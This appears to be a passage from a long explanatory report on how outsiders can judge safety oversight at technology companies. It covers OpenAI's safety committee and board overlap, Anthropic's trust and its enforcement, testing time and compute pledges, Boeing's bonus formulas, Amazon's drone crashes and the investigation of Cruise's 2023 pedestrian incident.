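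The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions. The committee stays in the non-profit, oversees safety and security in both the development and release of models, and may require the company to reduce risks. It may also halt a release, even one that meets OpenAI's own thresholds. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

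Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). They still mattered because OpenAI could previously have withdrawn those powers at any time. The company must now give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's non-profit, who are all of humanity.

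The limits of the committee's authority are harder to establish. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". Delaware's conditions name halting a release as the strongest measure but don't specify whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test, which is where the Hugging Face incident began. A regulator could ask OpenAI for the contract, and a journalist could ask whether the committee has ever ruled on a model that only employees were using.

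### Two formal requests for delay

When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. He testified to "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also delayed the model, and that he had met no pushback.

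This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its authority. As its chair, Kolter had some interest in portraying it as effective, but he was testifying under oath about events that could be checked against OpenAI's records. His answer also shows that a committee can delay a launch without a formal veto, by refusing to complete its review until it receives missing test results, so outsiders should look for requests for information as well as vetoes.

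The testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to measure that authority. Not For Private Gain finds the testimony encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. It is also unclear how long the delays lasted. Waiting two days for a late test report is very different from holding a finished model for two months while a rival launches. The absence of pushback might mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

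### What the committee hears and who helps it

Kolter is not on the company's board, but he may attend every meeting of the board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and any further information they get on safety and security. He is entitled only to what the directors are given, so if executives keep a problem from them, he may not hear of it either.

OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Contact with the teams is more valuable for oversight, since a researcher may mention a doubt that an executive left out of the briefing. OpenAI has not said whether staff can approach the committee without their managers knowing. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs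 before the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI gave it oversight of the investigation afterwards.

The members have other jobs (Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon), and a major model can come with hundreds of pages of test results. The 2025 agreements require the company to give the non-profit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

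The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed, such as employees borrowed from the company's safety teams. Those employees would know the models, but their careers would still depend on the executives whose plans they were checking.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the *Musk v. Altman* trial whether the non-profit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders no longer see the non-profit as an overseer. That may read too much into an answer about research staff, since a non-profit can oversee safety without doing research itself. Still, Taylor would naturally have mentioned the non-profit's oversight staff if it had any.

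Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, he was one of the five people who signed Not For Private Gain's assessment.

### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, which formally gives it complete control over who runs the company. But the two boards have mostly the same members. A year after the agreements, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company. Altman is one of the nine. If the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors, most of those voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

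The attorneys general anticipated part of this problem. They required Kolter to stay off the company's board and gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who was also not on it. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

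The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI made it for publicity, since it followed the uproar over the Hugging Face incident. It was the minimum, as the agreements required one more such director and OpenAI added one. But Christiano may matter more than that count suggests, because he also joined the Safety and Security Committee. There he gives Kolter a colleague who can read the technical evidence critically and has no duties to the company's shareholders. If the other members are the same as in November 2025, however, three of the committee's five members still sit on the company's board and could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

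Kolter's position is reasonably secure. Boards can usually change the membership of their committees, so the nine shared directors could probably replace him. But the agreements name him as the initial chair, and removing him after a dispute over a launch would attract the attention of two attorneys general.

Financial interests are harder to deal with. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion, so even a director who cares only about the Foundation's charitable work has a reason to want the company to grow quickly. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The rule requires them to ignore shareholders'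 interests in safety decisions, but outsiders cannot see what a director had in mind when voting.

The agreements require OpenAI to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards its mission, and this report could answer many of these questions. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026. The first was due around the end of October, a year after the restructuring, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has met that deadline. An outsider should check the report for the dates of the two requests for delay and the number of people who work for the committee. A report that omits these details and covers only grants and good causes will also be informative.

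### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders, and until it prepared to sell shares to the public, outsiders could not verify much of the arrangement. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 22 October 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed its prospectus with the trust agreement attached. Critics had requested this information for years, but Anthropic released it because investors had a legal right to it.

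When Anthropic's lawyers described the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), the Trust could choose one of five directors and was due to gain the right to choose three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it can now generally elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors.

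The founders have most of the remaining power. A company they own holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the general votes, enough to choose the other three board members. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the votes of the public shareholders, and that it lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

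The trust's power over a particular launch is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus. Apart from withholding approval of the Risk Reports that require it, trustees who object to a launch can only advise against it or replace directors. The new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This could change the company's direction over a year, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

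A right to choose the majority of directors also gives less control while a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that the trust had filled only three of its four seats on 7 October 2026. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and an investors' representative. Under the company's charter before it listed its shares, the chief executive had the deciding vote if the board split evenly, though that rule may have changed since. An outsider should count the directors in place and find out who breaks a tie.

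Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps to oversee the safety and security of the company's models. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report. The trust had chosen both. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. OpenAI's committee therefore has the clearer power to stop a launch.

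Anthropic's directors have better protection against removal. Executives can't dismiss Narasimhan or Liddell from the board because that power generally belongs to the trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. The separation is incomplete, however, because Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

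The trustees choose their own successors, although the founders helped to select the first ones. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced his work as a trustee, but trustees who know they could become executives have something to lose by antagonising the current ones. Requiring trustees to wait two years before taking a job at the company would remove most of that concern.

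The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. All have run or advised large institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That makes the third check important. It isn't clear whether the trust has its own technical staff, but it has the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, which would give it access to expertise when it most needs it.

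### Who can enforce the trust agreement

A trust protects the public only if someone can make the company and the trustees keep to its terms. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company all have the right to enforce the agreement. Other shareholders can sue to enforce it only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that stake until the case ends.

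Few investors could meet that test. Before the listing, Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a large enough stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Anyone who first bought shares when trading began in November 2026 could not meet the test until November 2027 at the earliest. Suppose the trustees left a board seat empty for two years in breach of the agreement, and neither Anthropic nor its founders objected. A pension fund with $500 million of shares could complain publicly and sell, but it could not go to court over the breach unless much larger shareholders joined it. Sharma stresses that the threshold applies only to the trust agreement, so shareholders keep their other legal remedies.

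OpenAI's structure has an advantage because two attorneys general can act on the public's behalf without owning shares or needing the company's permission. But this protection depends on officials who have many other duties and face elections.

The trust's opponents may also be able to change its terms. Before the agreement was public, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Mowshowitz draws a narrower conclusion from the prospectus, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees hold a special class of shares that carries votes on a few matters.

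The founders therefore can't dismiss the trust on their own, which protects it if they and their staff disagree. That protection is weaker when founders and staff want the same thing, such as a release that would raise the value of everyone's shares.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board learned in November 2023 how much employees can matter. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. As the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, it did not need investors' consent, and nobody has shown that it exceeded its legal powers.

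The decision lasted four days. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman came back as chief executive, and all the directors who had removed him left the board except D'Angelo, who later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review Altman's dismissal, found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between him and the directors, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of their development. People often describe the episode instead as a safety board losing to a commercial company. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. On the available evidence, though, an outsider shouldn't count the dismissal as a failed attempt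 to stop a dangerous launch.

A board's trust in its chief executive bears on safety because part-time directors depend heavily on what he tells them. If they stop believing him, they can't rely on his account of a model's test results either. OpenAI's directors lost that trust in 2023 and used their strongest power, firing the chief executive, but they could not make the decision last. They had given staff and investors little explanation, and they had no way to keep the company running if its employees walked out.

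Delaying a model is much less disruptive than removing a chief executive. The chief executive keeps his job, the staff keep their shares, and the product may appear a few weeks later. This may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance, and it suggests that a modest power can be more useful in practice than a drastic one. Anthropic's trust relies mainly on a drastic power, since its strongest response to a bad decision is to replace directors, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive. Before relying on such a power, an investor should ask whether the company's staff would stay if the board used it, and how long the company's money would last if they left.

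## Following the money, time and staff

The right to stop a launch does little good if the person who holds it has no time to find problems. The robotaxi company could give its head of safety a veto and a direct line to the board, but send her the rain tests only five days before the launch. She would probably sign off because she would have had time to find little to object to. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a company's priorities from how much time, money and staff it gives its reviewers, and from what the people who must agree to a delay would lose by it.

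### What six weeks of testing buy

Suppose the cars have one serious flaw, and the reviewers have a 20 per cent chance of finding it in each week of testing. Their chance of missing it six weeks in a row is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent, so they have about a 74 per cent chance of finding it within six weeks.

The example assumes that every week of testing is equally productive. Reviewers may run the most promising tests first, which would make the early weeks more productive than the later ones. A short test also has almost no chance of catching flaws that take time to appear, like a brake part that fails only after months of wear. The example also assumes that the reviewers are testing the version the company will launch. If engineers install new software in week five, much of the earlier work may no longer apply.

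The number of reviewers matters as much as the length of the review. If half the reviewers get through half as much testing, half the team does only as much in six weeks as the full team does in three, and finds the flaw only 49 per cent of the time. A company could halve the team without changing its published six-week review.

A clean result also means less after a short test. If there was a 30 per cent chance of such a flaw, one week without finding it lowers that chance to about 26 per cent, while six weeks lower it to about 10 per cent. "Our reviewers found no serious problems" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long they looked. Still, a sensible company stops looking at some point, because more time is not always worthwhile. The sixth week raises the chance of finding the flaw by less than seven percentage points.

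### Testing periods at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models, after spending six months testing GPT-4. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had fewer resources as well as less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who thought the company should have become more cautious, not less. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* names o3 as the model testers had only days to evaluate.

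With the weekly odds in the example, testers would find the flaw 9 per cent of the time in three days and almost always in six months. The real gap was probably smaller, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and some testers may have worked on earlier versions of o3 before the final one arrived. But an automated test checks only for problems its writer anticipated, so it is a poor substitute for time spent testing a model with new abilities.

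To compare two releases fairly, an outsider needs to know when testers first received any version of each model, when they received the final version, and when the company released it. A six-month test gives less assurance if testers spent it on early versions and then had only two days with the final one.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised more testing and security work before any release of Astra, Axios reported. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes that summer's training pause as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, and expand its monitoring, so the pause did not add two weeks of product testing.

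OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. If so, they should outlast the attention the incident attracted. The next model OpenAI releases without an emergency will be a better guide to its normal testing schedule than Astra.

A fixed minimum would make testing time easier to check. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as those that emerge over long tasks or when many copies work together. In the earlier example, testers would have a 27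 per cent chance of finding the flaw in ten days and about a 94 per cent chance in 90.

The fingerprint would establish the date and the version, which outsiders usually don't know. It would not ensure that anybody used the time well, since a developer could file the fingerprint and then do nothing with the model. A mandatory wait could also delay a repair, so the proposal lets the auditor release a particular version early to deal with a specific incident.

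### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

Companies sometimes promise resources as well as time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* committed 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date" to the problem over four years. Computing power, or compute, comes mainly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Researchers need it for large experiments, so a team without it may be unable to test its best ideas.

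OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received close to 20 per cent. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reset every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

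The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The first account suggests that the team lost resources along with its most powerful advocate, while the second suggests that the company had never planned how to meet its pledge. In both cases, the team depended on executives who could refuse its requests every three months.

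The reporting is strong evidence that the team asked for computing power and executives refused it, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise as written. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until a large final instalment. On the last reading, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing by May 2024 and still have been on course. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company could have counted work done elsewhere.

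The words "secured to date" also made the pledge smaller than it sounded. If a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a promise, 20 per cent is 20,000 chips. If it has 400,000 two years later, those 20,000 are 5 per cent of the total. Matching percentages can also mislead when they are shares of different totals. OpenAI's 20 per cent estimate for its monitoring in August 2026, for example, is a share of a different total from the 2023 pledge and does not fulfil it.

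Outsiders could check a promise that named the recipient, the amount and the period. For example, a company could promise a named team at least 5,000 chips in every quarter until July 2027 and publish how many the team received each quarter. If no such figures exist, job candidates can ask the team they would join when it last requested more computing power, how much it got, and who decided.

### Counting safety staff

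A company can announce that it has hired more safety staff while giving each of them more to review. Suppose a developer grows from 400 employees to 1,200, and its safety staff from 20 to 30. The safety staff have grown by half but fallen from 5 per cent of the workforce to 2.5 per cent. If launches have risen from 10 a year to 30, the number of launches per safety employee has also doubled. That number is usually more useful than the share of the workforce, because hiring salespeople lowers the share but does not by itself create more to test.

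Companies rarely publish the numbers for this comparison, so outsiders have to assemble them from job notices, staff profiles and news reports. Kahn put the Superalignment team at about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, roughly 3 per cent of the 770 or so employees the company had six months earlier. That figure excludes other OpenAI teams that worked on safety. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members within the company, and some may have continued similar work.

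Outsiders can count departures more easily than staff. Fortune (2024) named eleven researchers who had left OpenAI that year, including Leike and Sutskever. The company also disbanded its AGI readiness team, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. A list of departures can't show whether the safety staff shrank, because it leaves out new hires. It does show that the company lost experienced researchers, which a headcount would miss if the same number of recent graduates replaced them.

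Some of the people who matter most to safety don't have "safety" in their job titles. A count of safety staff would not have changed when Uber went from two operators to one in each test car. The count should also include overseers such as OpenAI's board committee, which may have no dedicated staff.

### Boeing's bonus formula

Executives who decide how much time and money reviewers get are often paid for results that a delay would harm. Boeing is a useful case because it has published three versions of its bonus formula since 2023. *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024) describes how the company changed the formula after a fuselage panel blew out in January 2024. Boeing's 2026 *Proxy Statement* describes another change.

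| Year | Weight on financial results | Weight on operational goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75% | 25% |
| 2024, airliner business | 40% | 60%, all classed as safety or quality |
| 2025, whole company | 80% | 20%, for safety and "execution" |

For people in the airliner business, the weight on operational goals rose sharply after the accident and fell below its old level a year later. Boeing kept the 2025 structure for 2026. It says the single company-wide score is meant to unify its workforce, and it told shareholders that the scorecard maintains a focus on safety. But the 20 per cent also covers progress on aircraft development and commitments to customers, and Boeing assigns no fixed weight to any goal within it. The directors who set pay decide the score after reviewing the year as a whole.

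The amounts are small for the chief executive. Ortberg's target pay for 2025 was $22 million, including an annual bonus of $3 million. If the directors had given Boeing zero for safety and execution instead of the target score, he would have lost $600,000, or less than 3 per cent of his target pay. The company scored 131 per cent overall, and he received a bonus of $3.93 million.

The same score applies to Boeing's entire executive team and more than 100,000 other employees, presumably including the safety chief, Don Ruhmann. If so, most of his bonus score depends on cash flow, earnings and revenue, even though he has a direct line to Ortberg and the board.

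Boeing has other ways to penalise unsafe conduct. Directors can reduce an executive's bonus to nothing for poor individual performance, which includes safety, and can recover past bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligent supervision made a product unsafe. For 2025 they gave every top executive the standard individual score. Executives can also lose pay when a safety failure hurts financial results. They received nothing from the performance-based share awards granted in 2023, partly because production slowed after the panel accident and reduced cash flow. But that penalty came only after a public accident. A hazard that has not yet hurt anyone does not reduce cash flow, and delivering the affected aircraft on time increases it.

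Executives can meet some safety targets even as risk rises, because of what those targets measure. Boeing's 2024 goals included delivering 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023. Clearing old stock might free workers for other tasks, but rushing would also help to meet this delivery target. Another goal was to reduce employee injuries, which protects workers but shows little about whether the aircraft are safe. Boeing also counted the hours that staff spent correcting faulty work, which fell by 60 per cent across its aircraft programmes in 2025. Those hours fall when work improves, but also when a mechanic notices a badly drilled hole and doesn't record it.

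The 2024 share awards included two safety tasks, with a penalty if Boeing finished them late. One was to survey how well employees had absorbed the safety management system. Executives would meet that condition even if the results were terrible. The other was to set limits on production, including rules for when an aircraft needs a safety assessment before it can move down the line. This was a better condition because it required a change in how the factory worked.

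A bonus target is harder to manipulate when someone outside the executive's control measures the result. Boeing could, for example, reward executives when airlines and FAA inspectors find fewer faults in aircraft it has declared finished. If staff hid faults to reduce correction hours, the airlines and inspectors would tend to find more.

### Could the company afford to wait?

Sharma proposes that, before approving a launch, a board should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to its cash, its forecasts to investors and its staff's pay. This would test whether the company could use a pause as a safeguard without causing a financial crisis. Sharma offers 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every pause.

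A hypothetical AI developer has $400 million in cash, and its lenders can demand repayment if that falls below $150 million. It spends $60 million a month on computing and $30 million on everything else, and its existing products bring in $20 million, so it loses $70 million a month until its new model launches. After a 60-day delay, it would have $260 million left. After 90 days it would have $190 million, but its contracts also promise customers $50 million in refunds if the model is more than 60 days late. Paying those would leave it with $140 million, and the lenders could demand repayment.

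The safety officer in this company has formal authority to stop a launch for as long as necessary, but everyone involved knows that she can delay it for only about two months. The company could have survived the full 90-day delay if its contracts had promised the model "once it passes safety review" instead of by a date.

A developer can't easily get out of a commitment to a computing supplier if it must pay for reserved chips whether or not it uses them. During a pause, it may be able to use some of the chips for safety tests or existing products, so not all of the money is wasted. Commitments to customers are harder to get out of when other businesses have planned around the launch, as the airport did in the robotaxi example. Executives are under more pressure to go ahead if they lose their bonuses for missing a revenue target.

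Investors can look for large purchase commitments in a listed company's filings, and customers can read the delivery terms in their own contracts. Public launch dates are another clue. OpenAI had announced none for Astra, which probably made the delay in August 2026 easier. Sharma notes that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model. Such a warning takes little effort to write, but it makes a later delay easier to defend to shareholders. Neither company appears to have published a 90-day test.

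### Amazon's missing landing switches

Resources also affect what engineers build into a product, but outsiders can easily read too much into a company's removal of a part. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones crashed in light rain at its test range in Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first drone cut power to its propellers at 217 feet and fell to the ground, and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet.

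Both drones used lidar, which measures distance with lasers. NTSB documents attributed the crashes to false readings that caused the drones' software to register a landing. A software update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. Amazon's previous drone also had squat switches, two metal prongs on its underside that were pushed in when it landed. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the newer MK30 had no such switches and relied on its sensors and software alone.

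The engineering gives some support to the conclusion that Amazon saved money on a safety part and lost two drones as a result. Both drones had the same update and flew in the same rain, so a second lidar unit might have failed in the same way as the first. A switch that needs physical contact with the ground fails for different reasons, which makes it a useful backup.

An Amazon spokesperson called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, according to Futurism's *Droning On*. Amazon has a point, because the outcome would have depended on how the software weighed a switch's signal against the lidar's. Switches can also stick, and if a stuck switch indicates that a landed drone is still flying, its propellers may keep turning near people. Cost may not have been the reason for the removal.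 The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025) reported that, according to people familiar with the programme, the removal could reflect a change in how Amazon planned to deliver goods.

The crashes also happened at a test range, where a company is supposed to discover such faults. Amazon paused its experimental flights soon afterwards to change the software, but said the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. The pause is therefore poor evidence that a safety officer stopped the programme.

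Because Amazon removed the switches, outsiders have reason to ask for its hazard analysis of that change and for the results of the rain tests it ran on the update before the December flights. If engineers had considered a false lidar reading and had a sound reason to think the drone would keep flying, Amazon made a defensible choice that turned out badly. If nobody had considered it, a regulator would want to know how long reviewers had to examine the new design and whether anyone had asked for more time.

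## Reading investigations after an incident

Suppose the robotaxi company opens on 1 March, and nine days later one of its cars hits a pedestrian in heavy rain. Investigators could truthfully report that the software miscalculated the car's stopping distance on a wet road. They could also report that the vice president for operations approved the launch alone, after reading a written request for six more weeks of testing. If they report only the software error, the company can correct it and still let the vice president approve the next release in the same way.

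An investigation is often the best evidence an outsider will get about who decided what, because an accident can expose emails, minutes and testimony that a company would otherwise keep private. But investigators mostly answer the questions they were given, so it helps to read the pages on scope and method before the findings.

### Five tests of an investigation

A statutory investigation is an inquiry by a public body with legal powers to obtain evidence. In a commissioned investigation, the company orders the inquiry, pays for it and sets its scope. The same five questions apply to both.

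| Question | Statutory investigation | Commissioned investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it? | A public body, under a law the company cannot change | The company or its board |
| What was out of scope? | Whatever lies outside the body's legal remit | Whatever the company left out of the instructions |
| What could the investigators see? | Records and witnesses they can compel | What the company hands over, and whoever agrees to talk |
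| Who could edit the report? | The public body, though companies may comment and protect trade secrets | Often the company, which may also decide whether to publish |
| Does it name decisions? | Often, if the body examines management as well as the machine | Only if the instructions allow it |

Investigations commissioned by a company are usually faster than government ones. The NTSB reported on Uber's crash in Tempe 20 months after it happened, whereas the robotaxi company Cruise published a law firm's report on its own accident in under four months. A company can give the investigators it hires immediate access to its systems, while a regulator might spend weeks arguing for it.

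Statutory investigations also have gaps. The NTSB chooses which road crashes to examine and relies on the companies involved for some technical knowledge. Prosecutors can determine whether someone broke the law without finding out who could have stopped a launch.

Companies have legitimate reasons to remove some material from a report, such as trade secrets or an injured person's medical details. An outsider should look for a statement of who made the cuts and whether the investigators thought any of them mattered. An outsider can also check whether the company's lawyers hired the technical experts, because the company may then be able to keep the experts' work confidential and publish only part of it.

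Passive sentences such as "It was decided to resume service" leave out who decided. A good investigation identifies the decision-maker's job title, what that person knew at the time, and who could have overruled them. It doesn't have to publish names, and with junior staff it is often fairer not to.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

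Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators and the press after the incident. Luu, who writes about the technology industry, published notes on the firm's report that trace the next day's events almost hour by hour.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00 where the dragging was discussed, and a 45-second video showing it reached the channel at 6:28. At 6:45 the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the head of communications considered sharing that video with journalists or changing the overnight press statement, which blamed the other driver and left out the dragging, but decided to do neither.

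Wood and his colleagues then briefed an adviser to the city's mayor at 10:05, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) at 10:30, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol at 11:30. Each time, Wood played the full video over a faulty internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Staff had discussed the dragging less than an hour and a half before the NHTSA call, while preparing for it.

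The senior leaders met at 12:40. The safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet, and Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said no.

That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, but also a written report that omitted the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video at 3:30 without technical trouble, and they asked about the dragging themselves. A follow-up report to NHTSA on 11 October omitted it again, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it. Cruise stopped its cars across the country only after the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Its safety and engineering teams had raised the idea about three weeks earlier.

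### What the law firm found and what it left out

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, knew of the dragging before the briefings. In the findings Cruise published, the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. But it concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. By its account, staff planned to rely on the video to show what happened and to answer any questions that followed.

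On communications, the report does well on the fifth test because it identifies who made particular choices and when. Vogt had insisted on approving every video and statement before release, and staff had abandoned the company's written playbook for incidents because they found it too laborious. The firm addressed its report to the boards of Cruise and GM, which gave it some distance from the executives it criticised.

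The firm's report is weaker on access to witnesses. The firm did not interview the regulators, although the DMV disputed Cruise's account of what it had been shown. It also did not interview two remote operators who had described parts of the accident to Cruise's internal review, one of whom had reported seeing the car already pulling over. The firm learned of their statements only after Cruise's large layoffs in December. When it contacted them, one declined an interview and the other did not reply. Their evidence might have changed the finding that nobody the firm interviewed had known about the dragging on the night of the accident.

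For readers interested in safety staff, the scope of Quinn Emanuel's report matters most. The report covered what Cruise said, but not the safety of its vehicles or its safety processes, which the law firm thought engineers could judge better. Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Neither firm had the job of judging whether Vogt and West were right to keep the fleet running, or whether the safety team should have been able to stop it.

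Public bodies with stronger powers reached harsher results. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete disclosures. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The law firm had limited its findings to the evidence it had reviewed so far, and companies sometimes admit offences to avoid a trial, so its report does not directly contradict the admission. Still, an outsider who read only the commissioned report would have formed a milder view of Cruise's conduct.

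Luu thinks that the conduct the lawyers condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If so, other companies may look better than Cruise mainly because nobody has published 200 pages about their worst incident.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Vogt and two other senior executives left, and nine more people followed in December 2023, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer and appointed someone to it on an interim basis. It did not specify in its announcement whom the officer would report to, or whether the officer could have grounded the fleet on 3 October over the objections of Vogt and West,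 so an outsider would still have had to ask what authority the post carried.

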